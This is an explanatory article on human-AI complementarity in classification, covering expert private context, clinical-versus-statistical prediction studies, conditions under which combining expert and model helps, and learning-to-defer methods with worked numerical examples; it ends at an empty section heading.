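# Human-AI Complementarity in Classification: When an Expert with Private Context Beats a Trained Model, and How to Find Those Inputs from the Features

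## What the expert knows and the model does not

Human-AI complementarity means that a human and a model together do better than either does alone. People usually hope for complementarity in classification, the task of sorting cases into a few classes, because the human knows something about the case that is missing from the model's data.

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding from the gut, the doctor has to admit them or send them home. Many doctors consult the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a whole number from 0 to 23 calculated from nine recorded characteristics: blood urea nitrogen, hemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or fainting. Guidelines treat a score of 0 or 1 as safe for discharge. The score does not include blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. *Auditing for Human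 Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) points out that the drug may also be missing from the electronic health record, for instance if the patient has rarely seen a doctor before. The emergency doctor can still find out about it by asking the patient.

Two patients can therefore have the same nine values, and so the same score, while the doctor who has talked to both has good reason to treat them differently. The score is hand-built and cruder than a modern classifier, but a better model would not help here, because any model that uses only those nine values must give both patients the same answer.

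### Terms and notation

The *features*, X, are the information the model receives about a case, here the nine values. *Private context*, U, is information about the case that the expert has and the model does not, such as the patient's reply about blood thinners. Some authors call it side information or unobservables, and some write it as Z. The *outcome*, Y, is the true class of the case, here whether the patient turns out to need hospital care. The *expert's answer*, M, is the class the expert assigns, and the model's answer is f(X).

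What counts as private context depends on the model. If the hospital adds a field for blood thinners and refits its model, blood thinner use moves from U to X and the doctor loses that advantage.

*Accuracy at an input* is the share of correct answers among all cases with the same features x, averaged over their private context. It is h(x) = P(M = Y | X = x) for the expert and g(x) = P(f(x) = Y | X = x) for the model. Suppose a hundred patients share the same nine feature values, ten of them take blood thinners, and only those ten need to stay. A model that predicts "discharge" at this input is right 90 times out of 100. A doctor who asks every patient about blood thinners and acts only on the reply is right every time. A colleague who asks the same question and admits all ten, but also admits fifteen others because they look pale, is right 85 times. The colleague is less accurate than the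 model at this input, despite having more information about every patient than the model does.

The averaging matters because of how a hospital could divide the work. A *deferral rule* reads only the features and decides whether the model or the expert answers. It cannot pick out the ten patients on blood thinners, since nothing in X distinguishes them, so if it treats equal inputs equally it sends the doctor all hundred or none. Let r(x) = 1 when the rule sends input x to the expert and r(x) = 0 when it leaves x to the model. The accuracy of the pair is then

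E[ r(X) · h(X) + (1 − r(X)) · g(X) ],

and the best rule sends to the expert exactly those inputs where h(x) is larger than g(x).

A deferral rule can therefore produce complementarity only if the expert is more accurate on some inputs and the model on others. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a matching result that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022: if one party's error rate is no higher than the other's on every input, combining them cannot beat the better one. Complementarity requires the pair to outperform the better of its two members, so a doctor who improves with the model's help but still trails the model alone has not achieved it.

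Private context can also be informative without changing the decision. If the features put a patient's risk at 70 percent and a conversation raises it to 85 percent, the doctor admits the patient either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the model's action after learning the human's information. They prove that the value of consulting the human equals the expected boundary regret. The value of the same knowledge may therefore depend on how bad each kind of error is, because that determines how high the risk must be before the doctor should act. When there are two classes and only accuracy matters, the threshold is 50 percent.

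### Extra information, better use, and luck

When an expert classifies a case correctly and the model does not, the expert may have had extra information, used the same information better, or been lucky.

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls the first two information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient has an information advantage over a model that has only the scan. If the radiologist notices a shape in the same scan that the model overlooked, that is a capability advantage. Capability advantages are common enough, because people can learn a task from a few examples, while a model may need many.

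Only the first of these advantages is private context, because only it can raise accuracy above the limit set by the features. Cases with the same features x fall into the classes in certain proportions, and nobody who works from x alone can expect to be right more often than the largest of those proportions, which is 90 percent in the example of the hundred patients. An expert with no information beyond the features may beat a mediocre model, but is still bound by this limit, which a good enough model with enough data will also reach. A doctor who knows about the blood thinners can exceed it. A capability advantage therefore tends to shrink as models improve, whereas retraining on the same features doesn't remove the advantage of private context, which lasts until somebody records the missing information.

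The two are easy to confuse in practice because both look like a human correcting a machine. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* reviews work advising researchers to name the specific source of any complementarity they hope for, rather than presume it. Possible sources include differences in information, objectives, and models of the world.

Researchers often compare several experts with one formula, and the expert who does best may only have been lucky. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wonders whether the "good" clinician is merely "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers. In one of the studies Meehl collected, fourteen counselors forecast the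 first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven counselors were less accurate than an equation with two variables. Three were more accurate, but none by a significant margin, so their lead could have been chance. Luck is even harder to rule out for single inputs, where a hospital may have only a handful of past cases to judge by.

### The broken leg and the box score

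The standard example of private context also comes from Meehl's book. An equation has a good record of predicting whether a certain professor will go to the movies on a given night. An observer then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should disregard the equation's prediction for that night. Broken legs are too rare to have been included in the equation, but the observer needs no data to know that one will probably keep the professor home.

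People have cited the case ever since in defense of human judgment. But in the same book, Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head, with "statistical" prediction by a formula or table. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later withdrew that exception because that study's statistics were inflated.

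The experts in these studies often had a great deal of private context. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how well counselors at the University of Minnesota and a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students. The clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counselors had the same two numbers, plus an interviewer's notes, tests of interests and personality, an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and siblings, further aptitude scores, and their own interview with each student. Their predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. Meehl in 1954 found no significant difference, while Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant. The 1954 reading looks safer because the sample included only 73 men. On either reading, the additional information gave the counselors no visible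 advantage over the clerk.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported the same pattern in *Science* in 1989, after nearly a hundred comparisons. Grove and Meehl then summarized a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, job training, parole, bankruptcy and many other subjects. Grove and his colleagues counted a study for one side only if the difference was fairly large, roughly the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the expert.

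In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, while the formula never had this advantage over the experts. Grove and Meehl attributed the experts' eight wins to a mix of sampling error and this extra information, which they suspected also helped the experts reach many of the ties. If they were right, private context did help the experts, mostly where they would otherwise have lost.

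Grove and Meehl looked for fields in which experts did reliably better and found none. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. But each study entered their tally as a single number, the median difference between the two methods. A doctor who did better than the score on one kind of patient and worse on all the others would count as a loss, and the tally would not show which kind of patient the doctor did better on.

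The rules for comparing experts with formulas hid such patterns too. Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of parole in Illinois compared prison psychiatrists with a simple count of 21 favorable and unfavorable factors. The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful. When they predicted success, two of them were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. Grove and Meehl left some comparisons of this sort out of the meta-analysis because an expert who may skip the hard cases has an unfair advantage. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide which method is more accurate overall, but someone who wants to split the cases between expert and formula would want to know which ones the expert skipped and how the formula did on those.

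### Knowing more and predicting worse

"How can experts know so much and predict so badly?" is the subtitle that Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, gave to their chapter on the subject. There is no contradiction in it, as a small model by Alur and colleagues makes clear. In their example the quantity to predict is a number instead of a class:

Y = X + U + ε₁,

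where X, U and the noise ε₁ are independent and average zero. The algorithm sees X and predicts X. The expert sees both X and U but thinks in crude terms, noting only whether each is positive or negative, and is a bit erratic as well:

expert's prediction = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂.

Let X and U both follow a standard normal distribution. Both the algorithm and the expert have some error from ε₁, which nobody can predict. Beyond that, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1 because it misses U. The expert's is about 0.81 plus the variance of ε₂, because rounding X and U to plus or minus one adds about 0.40 each. A perfectly consistent expert is therefore more accurate than the algorithm, but an expert whose ε₂ has a variance above about 0.19 is less accurate. Even then, the expert's prediction reflects the sign of U, which no algorithm can extract from X, so a forecaster could improve on the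 algorithm alone by giving the expert's prediction a suitably small weight alongside the algorithm's.

*Processing error* is the accuracy an expert loses by using the available information inconsistently or wrongly, as happens with rounding and erratic judgment. In one example from Meehl's collection, skilled judges could assess the factors that mattered but could not combine them into a valid prediction. They read interviews with clients and rated them on several fairly complex factors. A crude index that combined their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity.

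Private context may bring some of this error with it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish facts that a judge notices and the data omit, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanor or the judge's fatigue. Any face-to-face meeting can expose an expert to both. The counselors who forecast the grades of 543 students seem to have had this difficulty. When they knew the equation's prediction and were free to adjust it, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the equation's, though the result was only of borderline significance.

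According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), statistical models still typically match or exceed human experts in direct comparisons, despite the common intuition that dealing with a person directly yields valuable private information. For judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed. The emergency doctors whose decisions Alur and colleagues examined were arguably less accurate than the bleeding score, even though they apparently used information that the score lacks.

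An expert's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether, and in which cases, the expert's private context is useful. In 1954, Meehl asked for research to establish "the classes of situations in which each method is more efficient." For an expert with private context and a model without it, this means finding the inputs on which the expert is more accurate than the model, and determining whether the features alone can identify them.

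## Theory: when private context makes the expert more accurate

The expert's lead over the model at an input, h(x) − g(x), depends on how much the private context could improve accuracy at x, how much of that improvement the expert fails to achieve, and how far the trained model falls short of the best possible model on the same features.

### The expert's advantage at one input

Consider all cases with the same features x, and write P(y | x) for the share of them in class y. The best possible model gives all of them the most common class, and is right with probability max_y P(y | x). An ideal expert also knows the private context U and uses it perfectly. For each value u of the context, this expert picks the class that is most common among cases with both x and u. The *value of context* at x is the difference between the two accuracies:

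v(x) = E[ max_y P(y | x, U) | x ] − max_y P(y | x).

The expectation averages over the contexts that occur among cases with features x. A real expert is less accurate than the ideal one by the processing error, e(x), so the real expert's advantage over the best possible model is v(x) − e(x). A trained model may fall short of the best one by some amount s(x), because it had too few examples or too simple a form. The expert's advantage over the model a hospital actually has is therefore

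h(x) − g(x) = v(x) − e(x) + s(x).

For the hundred patients with identical bleeding scores, the value of context is 10 points. The doctor who acts only on patients' answers about blood thinners finishes 10 points ahead of the model. The colleague who also admits patients because they look pale loses 15 points to processing error and finishes 5 points behind it.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation for decisions with any payoff. They calculate the payoff a perfectly rational decision-maker would get with a piece of information and subtract the payoff the same decision-maker would get without it. Both payoffs assume perfect use of the available information, so the difference depends only on the information. Since nobody has recorded U, they can treat the human's decision as the information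 and measure how much it adds to the model's prediction. If the baseline is the full set of features, the value the decision adds cannot exceed the value of context, because the decision contains no more information than the expert had when making it.

### Context has to change the most likely class

Context never has negative value, because an ideal expert could ignore U and answer as the best model does. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published the general result that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out Good's proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. The proof assumes that decision-makers update correctly on what they learn and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly but then chooses the worst act.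 Real experts make less extreme mistakes, and e(x) includes the resulting losses. If an expert is less accurate at x than the best possible model, the cause is how the expert used the information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a counterpart to Good's result. A perfectly rational human can never do worse by seeing an AI's prediction, so any loss in practice must come from how people use the advice. The gain shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with what the human already knows. Private context is likewise less useful when the record already predicts it. If nearly everyone with a given record takes blood thinners, the doctor learns little by asking.

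The value of context also has a ceiling. No expert can be right more than 100 percent of the time, so

v(x) ≤ 1 − max_y P(y | x).

If 95 percent of cases with the same features belong to one class, context can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. An expert whose processing error is larger than that will be less accurate than the best model, whatever the expert knows. With two classes, context can add the most, up to 50 points, when the features make both classes equally likely.

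Many inputs are far below their ceiling. Let y\* be the best model's answer at x. Because P(y\* | x) is the average of P(y\* | x, U) over the contexts, the value of context can also be written as

v(x) = E[ max_y P(y | x, U) − P(y\* | x, U) | x ].

For each context, the difference inside the brackets is the probability of the most likely class minus the probability of the model's answer, y\*. It is zero whenever y\* is still the most likely class. The value of context is therefore zero unless some value of U that occurs with positive probability makes another class more likely than y\*. This value is the "boundary regret" of Shah and colleagues, with accuracy as the payoff.

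The condition applies only to decisions. In the numerical example from Alur and colleagues, the task was to predict a quantity under squared error, so any U that shifted the expected outcome had some value. In classification, a cue can be strongly informative and still have no value because it doesn't change the decision. Similarly, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that laboratory tests are useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

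In a real example, Alboni and colleagues studied what doctors learned by taking a history from 341 patients who had fainted. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reports their finding that a history of heart disease had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 45 percent for a cardiac cause, and that its absence excluded a cardiac cause with 97 percent accuracy. These figures imply that about 22 percent of all the patients had a cardiac cause, as did about a third of those with a history of heart disease. A non-cardiac cause is therefore more likely whether or not the patient has that history. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, asking about heart disease doesn't improve accuracy, but a doctor who worries more about missing a heart problem than about ordering a needless test still has good reason to ask.

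Now suppose the features put the probability of a cardiac cause at 50 percent, and the question works equally well on such patients. A "yes" raises the probability to 63 percent and a "no" lowers it to 10 percent. The doctor who asks is right 70 percent of the time instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, the answer can change which class is more likely only where the features put the risk between roughly 37 and 90 percent.

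### A worked example with three groups

Suppose the features divide cases into three groups, and the expert can see a cue that the model can't.

- Group A contains 70 percent of cases, and the outcome occurs in 5 percent of them. The cue is present in a tenth of the group and raises the rate to 32 percent. Without it the rate is 2 percent.
- Group B contains 15 percent of cases, with an outcome rate of 50 percent. The cue is present in half of them. The rate is 90 percent with it and 10 percent without it.
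- Group C contains the remaining 15 percent, also with a rate of 50 percent, and the cue is irrelevant.

The model is the best possible for these features. The expert reads the cue correctly and picks the more likely class, but reverses 10 percent of answers at random.

| Group | Share of cases | Model's accuracy | Value of context | Processing error | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
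| A | 70% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| B | 15% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| C | 15% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All | 100% | 0.815 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.80 |

In group A, the cue multiplies the risk by sixteen, but "no" is the better answer whether or not the cue is present, so context adds no value. In group B, the better answer depends on the cue. Overall, the expert gains 6 points from context but loses 7.5 to random reversals, ending up 1.5 points below the model. Although these totals alone would favor automating everything, a rule that sends group B to the expert and the rest to the model scores 0.863, well above either alone.

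Random reversals reduce the expert's accuracy most where the right answer is clearest. An expert who would otherwise be right with probability a, and who reverses a share r of answers, loses r(2a − 1) in accuracy. The loss is 9 points in group A, 8 in group B and zero in group C, where the expert's answers are already no better than chance. If the expert reversed 20 percent of answers, their overall accuracy would drop to 0.725, about 9 points below the model's, but deferring group B to them would still raise the pair's accuracy to 0.851. Deferring group B helps as long as the expert's answers there are better than chance.

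An expert can also consistently give the cue too much weight. In group A, an expert who says "yes" whenever the cue appears, because it is a strong warning sign, is right 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one who ignores it. Unlike in the broken-leg example, acting on a real and relevant fact makes the predictions worse here.

The remaining term, s(x), can make an expert look well informed. If the hospital had trained its model on too few cases from group A and the model were right only 84 percent of the time there, the expert would beat it by 2 points with no help from the cue. The hospital might conclude that its experts know something about group A that the model doesn't, but the advantage would disappear the next time it retrained the model.

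### Why error rates have to vary across inputs

The gain in the example comes entirely from the unevenness of the two accuracies across inputs. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out how much unevenness complementarity requires. They divide inputs into "regimes", within which the human and the algorithm each have a constant error rate, and assume that the final decision gives some weight to each of them in each regime.

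Donahue and colleagues give the example of doctors and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5, and there are two equally common kinds of record. Suppose the doctors' errors on the two kinds are 1 and 0.5, while the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. If the final decision puts 75 percent of the weight on whichever is better for that kind of record, the combined error is 0.53, which is still worse than the algorithm alone. Spreading the errors out, to 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctors and 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm, leaves the averages unchanged, but with the same weights the combined error falls to 0.45, better than either alone. The weights must also be sensible. With the original errors and 90 percent of the weight on whichever is worse for each kind of record, the combined error is 0.79, worse than either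 alone.

The general condition takes only a few lines. Let w(x) be the probability that the pair gives the expert's answer at x. The pair's accuracy is then E[g(X)] + E[w(X)(h(X) − g(X))]. If the model is the more accurate party on average, complementarity requires the last term to be positive, which is the same as requiring

Cov( w(X), h(X) − g(X) ) > E[w(X)] · ( E[g(X)] − E[h(X)] ).

The left side measures how closely the pair's reliance on the expert follows the expert's advantage. The right side is the accuracy lost by relying on an expert who is worse on average. If neither accuracy varies across inputs, the covariance is zero and complementarity is impossible. The covariance is also zero if the pair relies on the expert equally often at every input, however much the accuracies vary. In the three-group example, deferring to the expert on group B gives a covariance of about 0.050 and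 a loss of about 0.002.

The doctors and the algorithm can complement each other even when both do worse on the same kind of record. Donahue and colleagues give a version of the grading task in which the doctors' errors on the two kinds of record are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. The combined error is again 0.45, because the gaps between the parties are the same as in the previous version. This matters in medicine, where a blurry scan is harder for everyone to read.

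They also prove that a complementary system cannot reduce errors for every group of cases compared with the unaided human. They summarize this as at least one group doing worse, but the proof shows only that at least one group does not improve. Under strict deferral, for example, the expert decides the deferred cases just as before, so the error rate on those cases stays the same.

All this assumes that somebody knows where the expert is better. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that following whichever party is more confident can be less accurate than either party alone. This can happen even when both are calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which they give a 90 percent probability occur 90 percent of the time. Suppose an expert and a model judge 35 cases. In 27 of them both give the outcome a 90 percent probability, and it occurs.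 In 2 both give 40 percent, and it occurs. In 3 the expert gives 90 percent and the model 40, in another 3 the reverse, and the outcome occurs in none of these 6. Both parties are calibrated and each alone is right 30 times, but following the more confident one is right only 27 times.

The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. Any such rule is less accurate than the least accurate party on some set of cases, unless it always follows the same party. The only exception is that it can safely follow any party who is completely certain. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either independent predictions, which nobody can promise for a human and a model, or data on how the two sets of predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A deferral rule therefore needs an *expert record*, meaning past cases for which the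 features, the expert's answer and the true outcome are all known.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, a decision-maker who is unsure about the quality of the information can still combine their predictions in a way that is guaranteed to improve expected utility. The doctors and the algorithm with correlated errors could achieve complementarity only because the weights already suited each kind of record.

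Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined error in a regime lies between the human's and the algorithm's. This rules out gains within a single case, where each party has part of the answer. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated gains both within and across cases by fitting linear models to different sets of features for the human and the machine. As the two shared more features, the gains within cases shrank and the gains across cases grew.

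For two classes and a fixed input, the assumption loses very little. The model's answer at x never changes, so a pair that gets only "yes" or "no" from the expert can keep the model's answer, adopt the expert's, or perversely do the opposite of one of them. Gains within a case require either a richer response from the expert, such as a probability, or a task with more than two classes.

### When there are too many things to ask

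So far U has been a single cue. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) show that context can become less valuable when the number of possible facts is very large. This challenges the usual argument for human judgment, which is that there are countless such cues and a person can pick up whichever one matters. The paper illustrates that argument with the surgeon Atul Gawande's retelling of the broken-leg story, in which no formula can cover the "infinite range of such exceptional events".

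In Iakovlev and Liang's model, n yes-or-no covariates describe a person, and an unknown function of these covariates determines the outcome. Every evaluator sees a few standard covariates, such as lab results. An algorithm also receives a large, fixed share of the rest. A human evaluator learns a smaller share, but a conversation can tailor it to the person. Iakovlev and Liang favor the human by assuming that the conversation always reveals the most helpful facts. They define the value of context as the improvement in the person's payoff over an evaluator who sees only the standard covariates. This measure is more generous to the expert than v(x), which takes the expert's information as given.

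They prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as n grows, under two assumptions. The first is exchangeability: before the evaluation, nobody has any idea which nonstandard covariates matter or in which direction. The second is that the outcome's overall unpredictability stays constant as n grows, so a larger n makes the function more complicated without adding to the total information.

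The mechanism is averaging. Suppose there are 50 binary covariates, none of them standard, and each of the 2⁵⁰ possible profiles has its own independently drawn outcome. An evaluator who learns five facts about a person must still average over the 2⁴⁵ profiles that fit those facts, about 35 trillion. That average is almost exactly the overall mean, whichever five facts the evaluator learns. The person can choose among some 2.4 million sets of up to five facts, but even the best set moves the evaluation by only about a millionth of the standard deviation of outcomes. In the decomposition, P(y | x, u) hardly differs from P(y | x), so the value of context is close to zero.

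The algorithm can become the better choice even with surprisingly few covariates. If the human learns 10 percent of the covariates and the algorithm learns 90 percent, then under mild conditions someone who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm once there are 14 covariates. With 14, the human learns one well-chosen covariate and the algorithm learns twelve arbitrary ones. The result also holds across the whole population, so even the person with the most to gain from context can expect to gain almost nothing when the number of covariates is large.

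These results describe an average over all the functions that might link covariates to outcomes. For a particular function, context can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, a person's outcome is good if a standard covariate matches one nonstandard covariate and bad otherwise. Learning that nonstandard covariate reveals the outcome, and the other 98 covariates are irrelevant. The theorem allows for such cases, but under exchangeability nobody would know in advance which covariate to mention.

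### Experts who know what to ask

Doctors know which facts to ask about. An emergency doctor, for example, asks about blood thinners because they are known to make bleeding worse. This violates exchangeability in two ways, since the doctor knows both that the fact matters and in which direction. Iakovlev and Liang discuss such violations. A patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and the value of mentioning it does not vanish as the number of other covariates grows. The result can also fail when so few covariates are relevant that one conversation can cover them all.

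The assumption about constant unpredictability matters much less, because Iakovlev and Liang show that context still loses its value if outcomes become more predictable as n grows. Their conclusion depends mainly on how much anyone knows in advance about each covariate's role.

Research on history-taking suggests that a short conversation with a patient often gives a doctor much of the information needed for a diagnosis. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) collects the older estimates. Hampton and colleagues (1975) credited the history with 82.5 percent of diagnoses in 80 patients, Sandler (1979) with 56 percent in 630 patients, and Peterson and colleagues (1992) with 76 percent. Leuppi and colleagues found a lower figure of 41 percent in 243 patients with chest symptoms. Doctors could not come close to these rates by talking to patients if every question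 were as uninformative as exchangeability implies.

These are still poor estimates of the value of context. None of the studies compared the doctor with a model that had the patient's record, and much of a history consists of symptoms that the record may already contain. Hampton's doctors had also read a referral letter before taking the history. The studies are good evidence that a few known questions provide much of the signal, but they do little to show that the signal is private.

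Iakovlev and Liang add that if exchangeability fails for some covariates, whose meaning is known, and holds for the rest, the known covariates keep their value while the additional value of the others still vanishes. An expert should therefore gain from asking about blood thinners, but gain little, on average, from a longer, open-ended conversation in search of facts whose meaning nobody knows.

This makes lasting private context harder to find, because if every competent doctor knows to ask a question, a hospital can add it to its intake form. The facts that stay private are awkward to record in advance. Some, like the broken leg, are too rare to justify a separate field. Others matter only after an earlier answer, so a doctor learns them by asking follow-up questions that a fixed form doesn't include. Iakovlev and Liang point out that this distinction is less clear with language models,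 since a system that can hold the conversation can also ask follow-up questions.

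## Theory: what the features can and cannot reveal about where the expert is better

A hospital can find the inputs on which its doctors are more accurate than its model if it has kept the doctors' past answers along with the features and outcomes. It cannot calculate the value of context at an input, because nobody has recorded the context. If several cases have the same features, the hospital also cannot use those features to tell in which of them the doctor has just learned something decisive.

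### The optimal deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the best classifier f and deferral rule to pair with an expert. The pair makes the fewest errors when f(x) is the most common class at x and the rule defers exactly where

max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

The proof can treat each input separately because the choice at one input doesn't affect the choice at another. If the rule keeps x for the classifier, the probability of an error is 1 − P(Y = f(x) | x), which is lowest when f(x) is the most common class at x. If the rule defers to the expert, the probability of an error is 1 − P(M = Y | x), regardless of the classifier's prediction. The best rule picks the option with the smaller error probability at every x, which also minimizes the average error over all x. When the two probabilities are equal, either choice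 is optimal, and Mozannar and Sontag defer to the expert.

Under the earlier decomposition, the rule is to defer wherever the value of context is at least as large as the expert's processing error. If the hospital must use an imperfect model, then by the same argument it should defer wherever h(x) is at least g(x). If the cost of consulting a doctor is equivalent to, say, 2 points of accuracy, the doctor has to be at least 2 points more accurate than the model.

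### What the expert record has to contain

Applying the rule does not require observing U, because the expert's accuracy at x already averages over the private context. A hospital can estimate that accuracy by counting how often its doctors were right about patients with similar features. In the bleeding example, doctors don't have to record who takes blood thinners. Mozannar and Sontag train on the features, outcome and expert's answer for each case, and use the answer only to determine whether the expert was correct. For cases the expert did not judge, they train a model to predict whether the expert would have erred and use its predictions instead.

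The answers and the outcomes must come from the same cases. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, write the expert's accuracy at x as the sum over classes of P(Y = y | x) · P(M = y | x), which would let it be estimated from two unconnected data sets. But that formula holds only if answers and outcomes are independent among cases with the same features, and useful private context makes them dependent. In group B of the three-group example, the outcome occurs in half of the cases and the expert says "yes" in half, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.50, while the expert's real accuracy is 0.82.

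Under the formula, the expert can never be more accurate than the best possible model, because a weighted average of the class probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them. So an expert can beat that model at x only if the expert's answers are correlated with the outcomes among cases that share the features x.

Learning where an expert is better may take a lot of data. Mozannar and Sontag prove an upper bound on how far a learned classifier and deferral rule fall short of the best available pair. In one term of the bound, the sample size is half the expert's expected number of errors instead of the number of cases, so 1,000 past cases with an expert who is wrong 20 percent of the time count as 100. They read this as evidence that learning when to defer to an expert takes more data than learning when to abstain. Outcomes must also be available whichever way the expert decided, and they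 often aren't once a system is in use.

### Two ways to learn the rule

The more obvious method is to fit two models. One predicts the outcome from the features, and its confidence (the highest class probability) estimates max_y P(y | x). The other uses the expert record to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers to the expert whenever the expert's estimated accuracy is at least as high as the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag credit this method to Maithra Raghu and colleagues (2019). With enough data and flexible enough models, the method reaches the optimal rule, and moderate estimation errors cause only a limited loss of accuracy. For example, if the estimated gap between expert and classifier is never off by more than 3 points, the system can choose wrongly only where the true gap is at most 3 points, so it loses at most 3 points overall.

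Mozannar and Sontag's own method trains a single network. For a task with K classes, the network has K outputs for the classes and one more for "defer". A standard function, the softmax, turns these into positive numbers q that add up to one. For a past case with features x, outcome y and expert's answer m, the loss is

−log q_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log q_defer(x),

where 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert was wrong, only the usual classification loss remains, and training raises the output for the true class. If the expert was right, training raises both the true class and "defer", which compete because the outputs have a fixed sum.

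Averaged over all cases with features x, the loss becomes

−Σ_y P(y | x) · log q_y(x) − P(M = Y | x) · log q_defer(x).

A weighted sum of this form is smallest when each q is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + P(M = Y | x), so the optimal outputs are

q_y(x) = P(y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)) and q_defer(x) = P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)).

The outputs all have the same denominator, so "defer" is the largest exactly where the optimal rule defers. In group A, where the outcome occurs in 5 percent of cases and the expert is right 86 percent of the time, the outputs are 0.95 for no outcome, 0.05 for the outcome and 0.86 for "defer", each divided by 1.86.

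| Group | "No" | "Yes" | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.46 | Model answers "no" |
| B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | Defer |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |

A poorly chosen loss can make the system defer to the expert even where the model is more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag also analyze a version of an older loss, from David Madras and colleagues (2018), which weighs the classifier's loss against the expert's mistakes. At the optimum of that version, the system defers when the expert's error rate is lower than the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, rather than when it is lower than the classifier's error rate. In group A the entropy is about 0.20 and the expert's error rate is 0.14, so the system would defer, even though the model's error rate is only 0.05.

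Even with the right loss, the outputs need some interpretation. The 0.51 for "no" in group A corresponds to a true probability of 0.95. The expert's accuracy is the "defer" output divided by one minus itself, which here is 0.462 / 0.538, or 0.86. In an imperfectly trained network that ratio can exceed 1, and a "defer" output of 0.6 would imply an accuracy of 150 percent. With several experts, small errors in the outputs matter more. If there are ten doctors as good as this one, each with a separate "defer" output, the "no" output in group A falls to 0.10 and each doctor's to 0.09.

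*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each expert an independent output between 0 and 1 and using the softmax only for the classes. At the optimum, the softmax gives the class probabilities and each expert's output gives that expert's accuracy. This helps a hospital that wants to know how much better its doctors are than the model, for instance to decide which deferrals to skip on a busy night.

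### When training the classifier separately fails

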